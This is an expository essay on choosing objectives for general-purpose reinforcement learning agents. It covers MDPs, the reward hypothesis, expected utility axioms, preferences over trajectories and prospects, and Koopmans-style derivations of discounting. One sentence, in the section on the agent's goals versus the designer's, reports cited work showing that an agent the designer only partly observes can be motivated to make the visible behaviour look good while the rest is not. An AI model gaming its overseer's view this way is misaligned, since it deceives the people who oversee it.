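# Choosing a general-purpose objective for learning agents: rational preferences over sequential processes

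## What does it mean to choose an objective for a general-purpose agent?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which an agent, usually a computer program, learns by trial and error how to act. Someone has to give the agent an objective. By convention, the agent receives a number, the reward, after every action and tries to maximize the expected total of these rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less. This form of objective has worked well for games and many single tasks, but it may or may not suit an agent meant for any purpose. Much of the work on that question borrows from decision theory, the study of what makes preferences and choices rational.

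### The Markov decision process

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Sutton and Barto (2018), in the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, illustrate it with a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. The robot has two possible *states*, battery high and battery low. Its *actions* are to search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, when the battery is low, go home to recharge. After each action, the environment moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action, and the robot receives a *reward*, which is always a single number. The reward is 1 for each can and −3 if the battery runs flat and the robot has to be rescued. A discount factor, which sets how much less a later reward counts, completes the MDP.

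A state is "Markov" if it includes everything about the past that affects the future. Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement for choosing states, so if a past event affects what can happen next, the state has to include it.

A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions. Following a policy produces a trajectory of states and actions, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards along it, with each reward multiplied by the discount factor γ once for every step of delay:

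return = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

An agent that receives a reward of 1 at every step forever, with discount factor γ = 0.9, has return G = 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ⋯. Everything after the first term is 0.9 times the same series, so G = 1 + 0.9G, which gives G = 10. The first ten steps contribute about 6.5 of that. Without discounting, the return would be infinite, and so would the return of an agent that received 2 at every step, so we could not use their returns to rank the second agent higher.

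The discount factor γ can also determine which behaviour is best. In one of the textbook's exercises, an agent repeatedly returns to a fork. Going left gives a reward of 1 immediately and 0 on the way back, while going right gives 0 immediately and 2 on the way back. Left is better when γ is below 0.5, and right is better when γ is above it.

To find the best policy, one writes V(s) for the highest expected return the agent can get starting from state s. These values satisfy the Bellman equation:

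V(s) = max over a of { R(s,a) + γ Σ T(s′|s,a) V(s′) }

Here R(s,a) is the expected reward for taking action a in state s, T(s′|s,a) is the probability of moving to state s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states. So the value of a state is the largest total, over the available actions, of the expected reward and the expected discounted value of the next state.

The fork has three states: the fork itself, the left road and the right road. With γ = 0.9 the equations are

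- V(left) = 0.9 V(fork)
- V(right) = 2 + 0.9 V(fork)
- V(fork) = the larger of 1 + 0.9 V(left) and 0.9 V(right)

Their solution is about 8.5 for the left road, 10.5 for the right road and 9.5 for the fork. An agent with these numbers can look one step ahead instead of considering the endless future. It compares 8.7 for going left with 9.5 for going right, and goes right.

This makes planning tractable. A problem with n states gives n equations in n unknowns, whereas checking policies one by one soon becomes impractical, because even 20 states with 4 actions each allow about a trillion deterministic stationary policies. This method depends on the form of the objective. Rewards already collected are a fixed amount, and the discount accumulated so far multiplies every possible future by the same factor, so neither can change which continuation is best. With an objective that lacks this property,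 the agent may have to keep track of its whole history.

Even n equations can be too many to solve. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ states, and Sutton and Barto estimated that solving its Bellman equation exactly would take the computers of their day thousands of years. Agents for problems of that size have to settle for approximately good policies.

### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton turned the convention into a general claim. According to his *reward hypothesis*, "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected cumulative sum of one scalar signal, the reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) traces the claim to 2004, and its slides credit Michael Littman alongside Sutton. The computer scientist John McCarthy described intelligence as the computational side of achieving goals. The paper argues that if McCarthy and Sutton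 are both right, solving reinforcement learning is enough to build artificial intelligence.

The reward hypothesis is disputed. Skalse and Abate (2022) argue against it in *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, and Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) count it among the field's dogmas in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*. Bowling and colleagues prove a theorem that gives the exact conditions under which it holds, without affirming or rejecting it.

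The textbook argument for the hypothesis rests on examples where rewards have worked. Researchers have taught robots to walk by rewarding forward motion, and to leave a maze by giving a reward of −1 for every step spent inside. For chess, the natural rewards are 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else. Sutton and Barto warn against also rewarding the agent for capturing pieces, because it might learn to capture pieces even when doing so loses the game.

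Chess is an easy case, though. The rules define winning, so the designer has nothing to decide. The game ends, so there is no endless future to discount. Moves matter only through their effect on the result. A household robot has none of these advantages. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) repeat an earlier remark about how hard it is to put a dollar figure on a scuffed wall or a clean fork dropped on the floor.

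A designer working on one task can adjust the reward numbers until the behaviour looks right. The designer of a general-purpose agent must commit to a form of objective before knowing which preferences the agent will have to serve, and if some reasonable preferences do not fit that form, no reward numbers will represent them. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, observes that nobody had established that a fixed discount factor suits general-purpose use, for instance as a model of human preferences. The historical reasons for the MDP were practical. Richard Bellman's 1957 study grew out of a problem about replacing equipment, and Abel and Ho (2026) note in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that Markov rewards fit neatly into dynamic programming, the family of algorithms that solve problems through the Bellman equation.

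To test the hypothesis, we need a way to describe what someone wants without using rewards. Abel and colleagues picture a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and can steer a learning agent, Bob, only through rewards. We can then ask which of Alice's wishes can be expressed as rewards. Decision theory gives us a way to describe those wishes.

### Preferences, lotteries and utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes normative decision theory as a minimal account of rationality. The theory concerns how an agent's preferences should cohere, not whether the agent wants the right things. Expected utility theory is the orthodox account of this coherence.

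The starting point is a *preference relation*, which records for any two options whether the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent. A utility function represents the relation if it gives higher numbers to preferred options and equal numbers when the agent is indifferent. The representation is *ordinal* if only the order of the numbers matters, so assigning three options the values 3, 2, 1 or 100, 2, 1 represents the same preferences. It is *cardinal* if the relative sizes of the gaps between the numbers also matter.

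Choice under uncertainty needs the cardinal kind. Suppose an agent prefers chocolate to an apple and an apple to a banana. Should it take the apple, or a coin flip between chocolate and banana? As Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, explain, the ranking of the three outcomes cannot settle this, because it does not contain how much better chocolate is. The way out is to ask the agent to rank *lotteries*, which are probability distributions over outcomes, and to put conditions on that ranking. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's conditions, the vNM axioms, are these:

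- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries. Indifference counts as a comparison, having no view does not.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C. Preferences do not run in circles.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves their order unchanged.
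- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

Independence is the least obvious of the four axioms. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh defend it by imagining a coin that has landed but is still covered. The agent chooses between an apple and a banana, and gets its choice if the coin shows tails or chocolate if it shows heads. The choice matters only if the coin shows tails, so an agent that prefers apples to bananas should choose the apple. Critics have objected to independence, continuity and completeness, and several of the alternatives to expected return start by dropping one of them.

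The expected utility theorem states that a preference over lotteries satisfies these four axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent ranks lotteries by the probability-weighted average of the utilities of their outcomes.

The proof constructs the utility function, as an example with three outcomes shows. Chocolate, the best outcome, gets a utility of 1, and a banana, the worst, gets 0. By continuity, there is a probability p at which the agent is indifferent between getting an apple for sure and a gamble that yields chocolate with probability p and a banana otherwise. If p is 0.7, the apple's utility is 0.7. A coin flip between chocolate and a banana has an expected utility of 0.5, so the agent should take the apple over the coin flip.

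We can use the same number to make harder comparisons, such as whether an even chance of an apple or chocolate is better than an 80% chance of chocolate with a banana otherwise. By independence, we can replace the apple with the gamble that is exactly as good. The first lottery then becomes an 85% chance of chocolate and a 15% chance of a banana, so it is better than the second. Averaging the utilities gives the same figures, 0.85 against 0.8.

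The values 1 and 0 for the two ends were arbitrary. With 100 for chocolate and 20 for the banana, the apple would be worth 76 and every comparison would stay the same. Utility is therefore unique only up to scale and origin, like temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. On every such scale, the apple sits 70% of the way from banana to chocolate. Abel and Ho conclude that in reinforcement learning, a reward of 7 means nothing by itself and gets its meaning from the preference it helps to represent.

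This freedom does not always extend to the reward for each step. In an endless process with γ = 0.9, adding 2 to every reward adds 20 to the value of every policy, so the ranking of policies stays the same. But in the maze, where each step inside has a reward of −1 and there is no discounting, adding 2 to each of those rewards means the agent receives 1 for every step it stays. The best policy is then never to leave, because longer trajectories collect more of the added reward.

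The theorem also leaves open how utility relates to time. One can apply it to trajectories, but as Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out, each trajectory then counts as a separate item with its own utility, and the best action may depend on everything that has happened so far. To guarantee that utility breaks down into a reward for each step, preferences must also satisfy some condition that links one moment to the next.

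A common condition is *dynamic consistency*, which requires an agent to rank plans for tomorrow the same way today as it will tomorrow. Someone violates it if on Sunday night they would rather get up at six on Monday than at eight, but when the alarm rings they would rather keep sleeping. The Bellman equation assumes dynamic consistency because it values each state as if the agent will later do what looks best now. Recent work still combines this condition with the vNM axioms. For example, *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) starts from both to justify a popular rule for choosing actions at random.

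### The best policy and the whole ranking

When someone claims that a reward function captures a goal, they may mean that it makes the right policy optimal, or they may be making the much stronger claim that it ranks all policies correctly, including the bad ones.

Abel and colleagues show the difference with a small grid world that contains a goal square and a fire square, each of which ends the episode. The usual description of the task is to reach the goal as quickly as possible. This identifies the best behaviour but does not distinguish between walking straight into the fire and standing still forever. Most designers would care a great deal which of these a flawed agent did.

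For example, suppose that the fire is four steps from the start and the goal is five, that moves always succeed, and that γ = 0.9. One designer gives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for reaching the fire, and 0 for any other step. Another designer wants the agent to finish in fewer steps, and so gives −0.2 instead of 0 for every step that ends on an ordinary square.

| Policy | Return with free steps | Return with a charge of 0.2 |
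|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the goal | 0.66 | −0.03 |
| Stand still forever | 0 | −2 |
| Walk straight into the fire | −0.73 | −1.27 |

Both reward functions make the quick route to the goal optimal. They rank the other two policies differently, and under the second, an agent that could not find the goal would do better by burning.

Pitis proves a general result of this kind. Suppose a designer's preferences satisfy the vNM axioms and three further conditions about planning over time, dynamic consistency among them, and suppose an optimal stationary policy exists. Let U\*(s,a) be the true utility of taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on, and U\*(s′) the true utility of acting optimally from the next state. Then for any fixed γ from 0 up to but not including 1, the reward

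R(s,a) = U\*(s,a) − γ × (expected U\*(s′))

gives an MDP with the same optimal policy and the same optimal values as the true preferences. The formula works because adding back the discounted value of the next state returns U\* exactly. But that only guarantees the right verdict on a first action followed by perfect play. When imperfect play follows, the MDP can put two policies in the wrong order. The designer also needs U\* in order to write the reward down, which comes close to having solved the problem already.

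A proof that some reward makes the right policy optimal and a proof that no reward reproduces the full ranking of policies can both be correct about the same preferences. Which standard to apply depends on how close to optimal the agent will get. If it finds the best policy, the rest of the ranking doesn't matter. Pitis doubts that a general-purpose agent can count on finding it, and suggests that general-purpose preferences may be so complex that every agent, human or artificial, falls short of the optimum. An agent that is still learning falls short anyway, since it has to choose among imperfect policies.

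Pitis offers some reassurance for the weaker standard by showing that, with finitely many states, an imperfect policy's shortfall in true utility is a linear function of its shortfall in the MDP. This supports the hope that the two measures tend to improve together. But the relationship is not monotonic, so an agent can improve by the measure it is trained on and still do worse by the one its designer cares about.

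## What should the preferences rank: trajectories, policies or whole processes?

The vNM axioms apply to lotteries over outcomes, but what counts as an outcome is less obvious for an agent that acts over time than for a choice between apples and chocolate. The outcome could be what actually happened, the rule the agent followed, or the whole range of things that might have happened. Whether an axiom is plausible depends on which of these we choose.

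Abel and Ho organise the options using a distinction from linguistics between an expression's form and its meaning. "Eat out less" and "cook at home more" express nearly the same goal in different forms, though the second is easier to plan from. In reinforcement learning, rewards are the form, and their meaning is a preference over policies. To get from rewards to a preference, we have to decide how to combine the rewards into a value and how to derive a preference from that value.

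People who agree on the first decision can disagree on the second. Abel and colleagues (2021) compare policies by their value in the start state. Bowling and colleagues compare the histories that policies produce. Pitis instead starts from preferences over whole processes and asks what notation fits them.

### Trajectories leave out risks

The simplest option is to rank trajectories that actually occurred. Pitis objects that the outcomes of chance events are already settled by then. Suppose a robot can cross a room in one minute by squeezing past a vase, with a 10% chance of breaking it, or in two minutes by going around. It squeezes past without breaking the vase.

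In this trajectory, the robot makes a fast trip and the vase stays intact. This is better than the long way around if we judge by what happened, but it may be worse if we judge by what could have happened. The trajectory doesn't include the probability of the vase breaking or what the robot would have done if it had. Someone who hasn't decided which way to judge could strictly prefer each trajectory to the other, which violates *asymmetry*, a condition Pitis uses as one of the vNM axioms.

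Ranking lotteries over trajectories removes part of this objection. The shortcut is then a 90% chance of a fast trip with an intact vase and a 10% chance of a broken one, so the ranking can account for the risk. But Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, points out that people often consider what might have happened when they evaluate a trajectory. He doubts that such preferences satisfy independence. Someone who thinks less of a safe crossing because it was reckless values the same trajectory differently depending on the lottery it came from. Expected utility cannot represent this, because it gives each trajectory a single number.

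### Policies need a starting point

A policy does include what the agent would have done about the broken vase. But how good a policy is depends on where the agent is. Pitis describes an environment with two disconnected parts, where a different policy is better in each. For instance, "always turn left" might lead to the charger in one building and to a staircase in another. If we specify where the agent starts, we can rank policies from that point, but the ranking may not hold later, when the agent is somewhere else.

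Policies also contain instructions that may never take effect. If two policies differ only in what the agent would do in a room it never enters, it is hard to see why anyone should prefer one to the other. Bowling and colleagues treat the two as equally good because they produce the same histories.

### Prospects

Pitis proposes ranking *prospects*. In the 2019 version, a prospect is a pair (s, Π), representing the random process that results when the agent starts in state s and follows policy Π, which may depend on the whole history. The starting state is fixed and nothing has happened yet, so the prospect still includes all the risk. The economists David Kreps and Evan Porteus had already studied comparable objects under the name temporal lotteries. In 2023, Pitis redefined the prospect as the process itself, so two policies that differ only in what they do in the unvisited room give the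 same prospect.

A prospect does not include what happened before state s. Pitis therefore needs the *Markov preference assumption*, that preferences over prospects do not depend on the time or the history. The vNM axioms do not guarantee this, since they allow an agent at a junction to prefer different exits depending on the route it took there. Ranking trajectories does not avoid the problem, so Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh add a memorylessness axiom to rule out such preferences.

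Pitis gives four possible justifications for the assumption:

- One can consider only the preferences at the very start, when there is no history.
- The standard objectives for MDPs already imply it.
- Typical learning agents cannot condition on more than their current state, so it can serve as a design constraint.
- One can enlarge the state until the assumption holds.

The last of these works for any preferences over histories and continuations. Two histories that end in the same state go in the same group if they lead to the same ranking of every pair of continuations, and the groups become the new states. For example, if a robot should water a plant once a day, its histories that end in the hallway might fall into two groups, depending on whether it has watered the plant that day, and it could forget everything else it did earlier.

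So the assumption by itself excludes very little, but satisfying it may require many more states. Pitis notes that there may be uncountably many groups even if the original environment has finitely many states.

Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, develops a similar construction for problems with a fixed end date. It groups two histories that end in the same state if the decision maker is indifferent between them under every shared plan, and if they stay equivalent after any shared next step. Haskell proves that this grouping adds the least memory needed to evaluate plans step by step. The test is stricter than Pitis's because it compares the same plan after different histories, such as a traumatic one and a happy one. Pitis groups these two histories together if they lead to the same choices, even if one leaves the agent worse off.

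The expected utility theorem also needs comparisons between prospects that start in different states, such as one policy starting in the kitchen and another in the workshop. A running agent never faces this choice, because it is always in one particular state. Pitis imagines the agent choosing from behind a "veil of ignorance", a device John Harsanyi and John Rawls used to ask what people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. Pitis argues that for an artificial agent the veil is not entirely hypothetical, because the designer can give the agent any internal state, including any beliefs about the past, and may be unsure which internal state corresponds to which history. However, the designer cannot control the state of the outside world.

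Even for prospects, the case for independence depends on where the randomness comes from. Suppose an agent has two actions, each worth 10. If someone else flips a coin to pick the action, independence implies that the situation is worth 10. But an agent that makes its own choice might value being able to change its mind. Under the rule for random choice that Pitis (2026) defends, the state can be worth 10 + ln 2, or about 10.7. An independence axiom that covered the agent's own choices would rule out the extra 0.7. Pitis therefore applies the axiom only to "base prospects", in which the policy is deterministic and all randomness comes from the environment.

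### The case for histories

Pitis concedes that people's preferences over prospects are hard to find out, because a person can watch a robot cross a room but not everything that might have happened. Existing methods for learning from human preferences instead use preferences over actions in a given state, whole policies, complete trajectories or short segments. According to Pitis, none of these satisfies asymmetry without further assumptions, which researchers do not always state.

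People can at least look at trajectories. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh also consider them mathematically simpler. If there are countably many states and actions, one can list all finite trajectories, whereas pairs of states and policies form a large continuous space.

Bowling and colleagues favor ranking histories mainly because it lets someone state a goal before knowing the environment. Someone can want coffee without a mess before learning the layout of the building. The environment then determines which histories are possible, and the agent has to work out how to bring about a good one. If the goal were a choice of policy, stating it would already require much of that work. Ranking prospects has a similar drawback, because a prospect is a random process that we cannot describe without the transition probabilities.

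If the set of outcomes is to be independent of the environment, one has to rank histories that can never occur. Pitis gives the example of a chess agent asked to evaluate a game in which it plays the opening move e4 over and over, and sees no reason to require a preference about such a game. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh rank only trajectories that are possible in the given environment, which makes the set of outcomes depend on the environment again. Bowling and colleagues instead rank every finite history.

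They also need a rule for processes that never end, so they count policy A as at least as good as policy B if, from some length onward, A's distribution over histories of that length is always at least as good as B's, even if B is better at shorter lengths. This rule can leave two policies unranked even when the preference over histories is complete. Suppose only the running total matters, and A's total goes 1, 0, 1, 0, … while B's goes 0, 1, 0, 1, …. Neither policy stays ahead, so neither counts as at least as good as the other.

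Pitis replies that preferences over trajectories can be derived from preferences over prospects. Once we have turned preferences over prospects into rewards and discounts, we can add up the discounted rewards along any trajectory. This answers the theoretical question, but it is little help to someone collecting data, who would need the preferences over prospects first.

Comparisons that are easy to collect may also violate other axioms. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues, 2026) considers a person who judges a robot's position, speed and stability, and prefers whichever option is better on two of the three. If three options rank 1-2-3, 3-1-2 and 2-3-1 on these features, where 1 is best, then the second beats the first, the third beats the second, and the first beats the third, a cycle that no utility function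 can represent.

### Partial trajectories

People usually see only a short piece of behaviour, so Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, ask what someone is judging when they compare two such pieces. Their answer is the reward so far plus an estimate of what will follow:

score = r(s₀,a₀) + … + r(s_{T−1},a_{T−1}) + V(s_T)

Here s_T is the last state shown, and V is the person's own estimate of future reward from there, which may be wrong.

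Their example is a robot that should reach a treasure quickly. To put numbers on it, suppose there are eight squares in a row, with the robot on square 2, the treasure on square 8 and a penalty of 1 per step. In one clip the robot moves one square left, and in the other it moves two squares right. Someone who believes the row wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, will judge the clips differently from someone who believes the row ends in a wall.

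| Clip | Reward so far | Score if the row ends in a wall | Score if the row wraps around |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step left | −1 | −1 − 7 = −8 | −1 − 1 = −2 |
| Two steps right | −2 | −2 − 4 = −6 | −2 − 4 = −6 |

Two people with the same goal therefore make opposite choices. A common model based only on the reward so far predicts that both will choose the left clip. Another model scores each action by how far it falls short of the best one, and assumes that the person's beliefs are correct. If the row ends in a wall but the person thinks it wraps around, an agent using this model will wrongly conclude that the person attaches a large reward to going left.

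Marklund and Van Roy prove that their model can separate goals from beliefs, given two axioms. The first is that some reward function represents the person's preferences over lotteries of infinite trajectories. The second is that the person compares partial trajectories by imagining how each would continue, always using the same policy and transition probabilities. In this imagined future, the long-run share of time spent in each state must not depend on where the agent starts. If a pair (r, V) then reproduces all the person's choices between partial trajectories, r ranks infinite trajectories correctly. Mistaken beliefs change V, but they change r only by a constant at every step, which does not affect how it ranks infinite trajectories. The first axiom assumes that rewards can represent the person's goals, so the theorem is not evidence for the reward hypothesis.

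In an experiment, two simulated people wanted a robot to reach the corner of a five-by-five grid, but only one believed the grid wrapped around. The learning method recovered the same reward function from both, with an error of about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 after roughly 15,000 comparisons. It learned faster from pairs of trajectories that ended in the same state, because V then cancels out. Apart from random noise, the simulated people chose as the model assumes, so the experiment tests the learning method but not whether real people choose this way.

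With V set to zero, the model also covers people who ignore the future. It fails if people judge actions relative to the best alternative and are wrong about the environment. Because V depends only on what follows the last state, the model doesn't address Pitis's complaint about risks that the robot took earlier without bad consequences.

### The agent's goals and the designer's

The preferences may belong to someone other than the agent that acts on them. Bowling and colleagues call goals *subjective* if they concern the agent's own observations, and *objective* if they belong to a designer with a separate stream of observations. Suppose a cleaning robot knocks over a vase behind it and does not notice. Its history is the same as if the vase were still standing, so no reward computed from that history can penalise the accident, although a designer who sees the broken vase can.

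Bowling and colleagues adapt their theorem to this case by ranking the designer's histories instead of the agent's. The designer sends the agent rewards with the discount already applied, so the agent still receives one number per step.

The designer may also see less than the agent does. Marklund and Van Roy leave this case open, but cite work showing that an agent can then have an incentive to make the behaviour the designer sees look good while the rest is not good. The agent, in turn, may not know what the designer wants. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) treats the designer's reward function as random, so an agent's expected return averages over both what the designer might want and what the environment might do.

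## Must a rational agent discount an endless future?

The vNM axioms concern risk, not time. To find out what rationality might require about time alone, we can remove risk by supposing that the agent knows exactly what each option will bring. Each option is then an endless stream (x₁, x₂, x₃, …), where xₜ is what the agent gets in period t.

Economists had long treated impatience, the wish to have good things sooner, as a fact about human psychology. In *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, the economist Tjalling Koopmans (1960) showed that, for broad classes of streams, impatience follows from postulates that do not mention it. The result surprised Koopmans too, according to *Recursive Utility* (Becker and Boyd, 2002).

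### Koopmans's postulates

Koopmans assumes that a utility function U represents the agent's preference over streams, so the preference is complete and transitive from the outset. HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization* sets out the five postulates on U. In plain words, and with a preference that breaks each one, they are:

- Continuity: if two streams differ only slightly in every period, their utilities differ only slightly. Suppose an agent ranks every stream that never falls below 50 above every stream that does, and otherwise goes by a discounted sum. It prefers 50 forever to (100, 49, 100, 100, …), but the slightest cut to the 50 reverses this.
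- Sensitivity: the first period matters in at least one case. An agent that cares only about the long-run average breaks this, because no single period can change the average.
- No complementarity: the ranking of first-period outcomes does not depend on what follows, and the ranking of futures does not depend on the first period. Someone who likes variety breaks this by wanting pasta tonight if there will be rice tomorrow, and rice tonight if there will be pasta.
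- Stationarity: removing a shared first period and moving the rest forward leaves the ranking unchanged. Someone breaks this who prefers one apple today to two tomorrow, but two apples in 31 days to one in 30, as people who discount hyperbolically do.
- Best and worst programmes: some stream is at least as good as every other, and some stream is at least as bad. An agent that always wants more money, and can get any amount, has no best stream.

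### From the postulates to a recursion

Becker and Boyd give a short proof that stationarity and the absence of complementarity give utility a simple structure. Here (z, C) denotes the stream that starts with z and continues with the stream C. For any fixed future C₀, the function u(z) = U(z, C₀) scores first-period outcomes.

If two outcomes have the same score, they are equally good in front of C₀. Without complementarity, they are then equally good in front of every other future, so U(z, C) depends on z only through u(z). And if two futures C and C′ are equally good, stationarity makes (z, C) and (z, C′) equally good as well, so U(z, C) depends on C only through U(C). Together,

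U(x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = V(u(x₁), U(x₂, x₃, …))

for some function V, which economists call the aggregator. It rises with the score of the present and with the utility of the future.

Like the Bellman equation, this lets the agent plan one step at a time, and V does not have to be a sum.

### Why impatience follows

Suppose one day in an otherwise good life has to be bad, and an agent must choose whether it is today or tomorrow. Let g be a good day and b a bad one. If the bad day is today, the stream of days is Y = (b, g, g, g, …). If it is tomorrow, the stream is (g, b, g, g, …), which is Y with a good day put in front.

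Suppose putting a good day in front of Y were no improvement. By stationarity, putting another good day in front would be no improvement either, and so on, so no number of good days in front could raise the utility above that of Y. But Koopmans proved that repeatedly inserting the same outcome at the front brings the utility as close as we like to that of having the outcome forever, and good days forever are better than Y. So the extra good day must be an improvement, which means the agent wants the bad day later. By the same reasoning, it wants a single good day among bad ones to come sooner.

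This argument covers swaps followed by an endless run of one of the two outcomes. For other futures, Koopmans could establish impatience only in "zones", meaning certain combinations of present and future utility.

Koopmans, Peter Diamond and Richard Williamson described a related effect in 1964, which they called time perspective. If we delay two streams by one period and put the same outcome in front of both, the difference between their utilities does not grow, much as two objects seem closer together when they move farther away. The size of a utility difference depends on the scale used, but they proved that there is a scale on which this effect holds.

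Intuitively, if the agent gives the present some weight, less is left for everything afterwards, and stationarity repeats this division in every later period. In *How stationarity contradicts intergenerational equity*, Asheim, Banerjee and Mitra (2020) prove that if the preference is also continuous, and an improvement in any period makes a stream better, then the comparison between two convergent streams depends only on some finite number of initial periods.

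For example, an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 prefers receiving 0.5 per period to receiving 0.4 per period. It still prefers the first stream if, after 23 periods, that stream drops to 0 forever and the second rises to 1 forever. The economist Graciela Chichilnisky called this a dictatorship of the present.

### From a recursion to a discounted sum

Koopmans's postulates allow many aggregators besides a sum. One that Koopmans, Diamond and Williamson studied has, for a simple choice of its constants, the form

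V(x, U) = ln(1 + x + ½U)

Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 3, and the agent can have either 0.6 now and nothing next period, or nothing now and 3 next period. We calculate the utilities backwards from the point where the stream becomes constant. Getting 0 forever has utility 0, because ln 1 = 0. The utility of getting 3 forever solves U = ln(4 + ½U), so it is about 1.565.

| What follows the first two periods | Utility of taking 0.6 now | Utility of waiting for 3 |
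|---|---|---|
| 0 forever | ln 1.6 = 0.47 | ln(1 + ½ ln 4) = 0.53 |
| 3 forever | 0.64 | 0.58 |

The agent waits if it will be poor afterwards and takes the 0.6 if it will be rich. No discounted sum can reproduce this, because a shared future adds the same amount to both options.

*Maximizing Stationary Utility in a Constant Technology* (Beals and Koopmans, 1967) generalises the discount factor to such cases. The generalised factor is the rate at which present utility rises with future utility along a constant stream. In this example it is 0.5 for an agent that gets 0 forever and about 0.10 for one that gets 3 forever.

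In 1972 Koopmans added a postulate that rules out this behaviour. The ranking of what happens in the first two periods must not depend on anything from the third period on. The proof first fixes everything after some period T. An existing theorem about independent components then gives a utility of the form f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_T(x_T). By stationarity, the functions f₂, f₃, … must rank a delayed stream exactly as f₁, f₂, … rank the original. Additive utilities are unique up to scale and origin, so each function must be the previous one multiplied by the same constant δ. The result, after an extension to all bounded streams, is

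U = u(x₁) + δu(x₂) + δ²u(x₃) + …

which is the recursion with V = u + δU. The example of the bad day shows why δ is below 1. An agent that prefers (g, b, g, …) to (b, g, g, …) has u(g) + δu(b) > u(b) + δu(g), which holds only if δ < 1.

The added postulate is much easier to justify as a convenience than as a condition of rationality. In *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams*, Lauwers (2014) reports that Koopmans himself regarded independence between periods as a way to make the investigation easier, not as realistic. John Hicks objected that how much someone would give up now for more in a later period should also depend on what they will have in the surrounding periods.

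A constant discount factor also has odd consequences in economic models. Becker and Boyd describe one in which the most patient household ends up with all the capital, while the others consume nothing and spend their wages servicing debt. This is a reason to doubt that constant discounting describes people's preferences, and so to doubt that an agent meant to serve those preferences should use it.

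Stationarity means that an agent's ranking of two streams today stays the same if both are delayed equally. It is easy to confuse with dynamic consistency, which means that the agent's rankings on different days agree. An agent that applies the same ranking each day to the future from that day on has both properties or neither. An agent without stationarity must therefore either change its ranking with the calendar or abandon its plans.

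### A repair to the theorem

Koopmans's axioms hold only if u is bounded, a consequence he had not foreseen. They require the agent to rank all streams, including ones that grow without limit, and the discounted sum of such a stream can be infinite. This happens, for example, if u(x) = x, δ = 0.9 and the payoff doubles every period. Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008) set out to remove this restriction in *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice*.

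Bleichrodt and colleagues let the modeller choose which streams the agent has to rank, as long as these include every stream that eventually becomes constant. They prove that a discounted sum, with a continuous and non-constant u, represents the preference if and only if it satisfies these conditions:

- It is complete and transitive, the first period matters, and the preference is continuous among streams that are constant after any given date.
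- Every stream is exactly as good as some constant stream.
- If a stream is better than getting β forever, it remains better when β replaces everything after a sufficiently late date, and likewise for worse. They call this tail robustness.
- Stationarity holds, and trade-offs between the first two periods do not depend on what follows.

The discount factor is then unique. Continuity now involves only finitely many quantities at a time, so it is much easier to interpret than continuity over endless streams.

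If all the streams are bounded, as rewards in reinforcement learning usually are, tail robustness can be replaced with the requirement that a stream at least as good as another in every period is at least as good overall. This replacement is useful because tail robustness requires that the remote future matter little, which may seem to assume the conclusion.

Without discounting, some payoff streams have no constant equivalent, meaning a constant stream that is exactly as good. Consider a single payoff of 10 followed by 0 forever. Getting 0 forever is worse, but getting any positive amount forever, however small, adds up to more than 10. An agent that refuses to discount can reasonably deny that it needs a constant equivalent.

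### Adding lotteries

In *Stationary Cardinal Utility and Optimal Growth under Uncertainty*, Epstein (1983) extends the theory to lotteries over consumption streams. He assumes that the agent maximises the expected value of a continuous utility function, that its preferences are stationary, and that its ranking of uncertain futures does not depend on consumption in the first period.

These assumptions determine how the future enters V. For a fixed first-period consumption c, the agent ranks lotteries over what follows c exactly as it would rank them on their own. The utility of the whole stream and the utility of its continuation therefore represent the same preference over lotteries, and expected utility is unique up to scale and origin. So

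U(c, future) = v(c) + B(c) × U(future)

The discount factor B(c) varies with consumption. If it is 0.95 after an ordinary day and 0.8 after a feast, then a day that follows one ordinary day and one feast counts for 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76 of its value.

Epstein proves that B(c) is always below 1. The reason is that enough repetitions of c in front of two different futures must make them almost equally good, and each repetition multiplies the difference between them by B(c). (Axioms for MDPs, which rank prospects instead, need a separate argument for this bound.)

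Impatience now holds for all streams, not just in certain zones. If c forever is better than c′ forever, the agent prefers to get c before c′, whatever comes next. Epstein checked that this does not depend on how closeness between streams is measured, and concluded that uncertainty itself strengthens the case for discounting. A more cautious reading is that the result comes from expected utility, which forces V to be linear in future utility even for an agent that never actually faces a risk.

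An actual risk of death is a different reason to discount. Becker and Boyd find that, for a related kind of agent, a constant probability p of dying in each period has the same effect as multiplying every discount factor by 1 − p.

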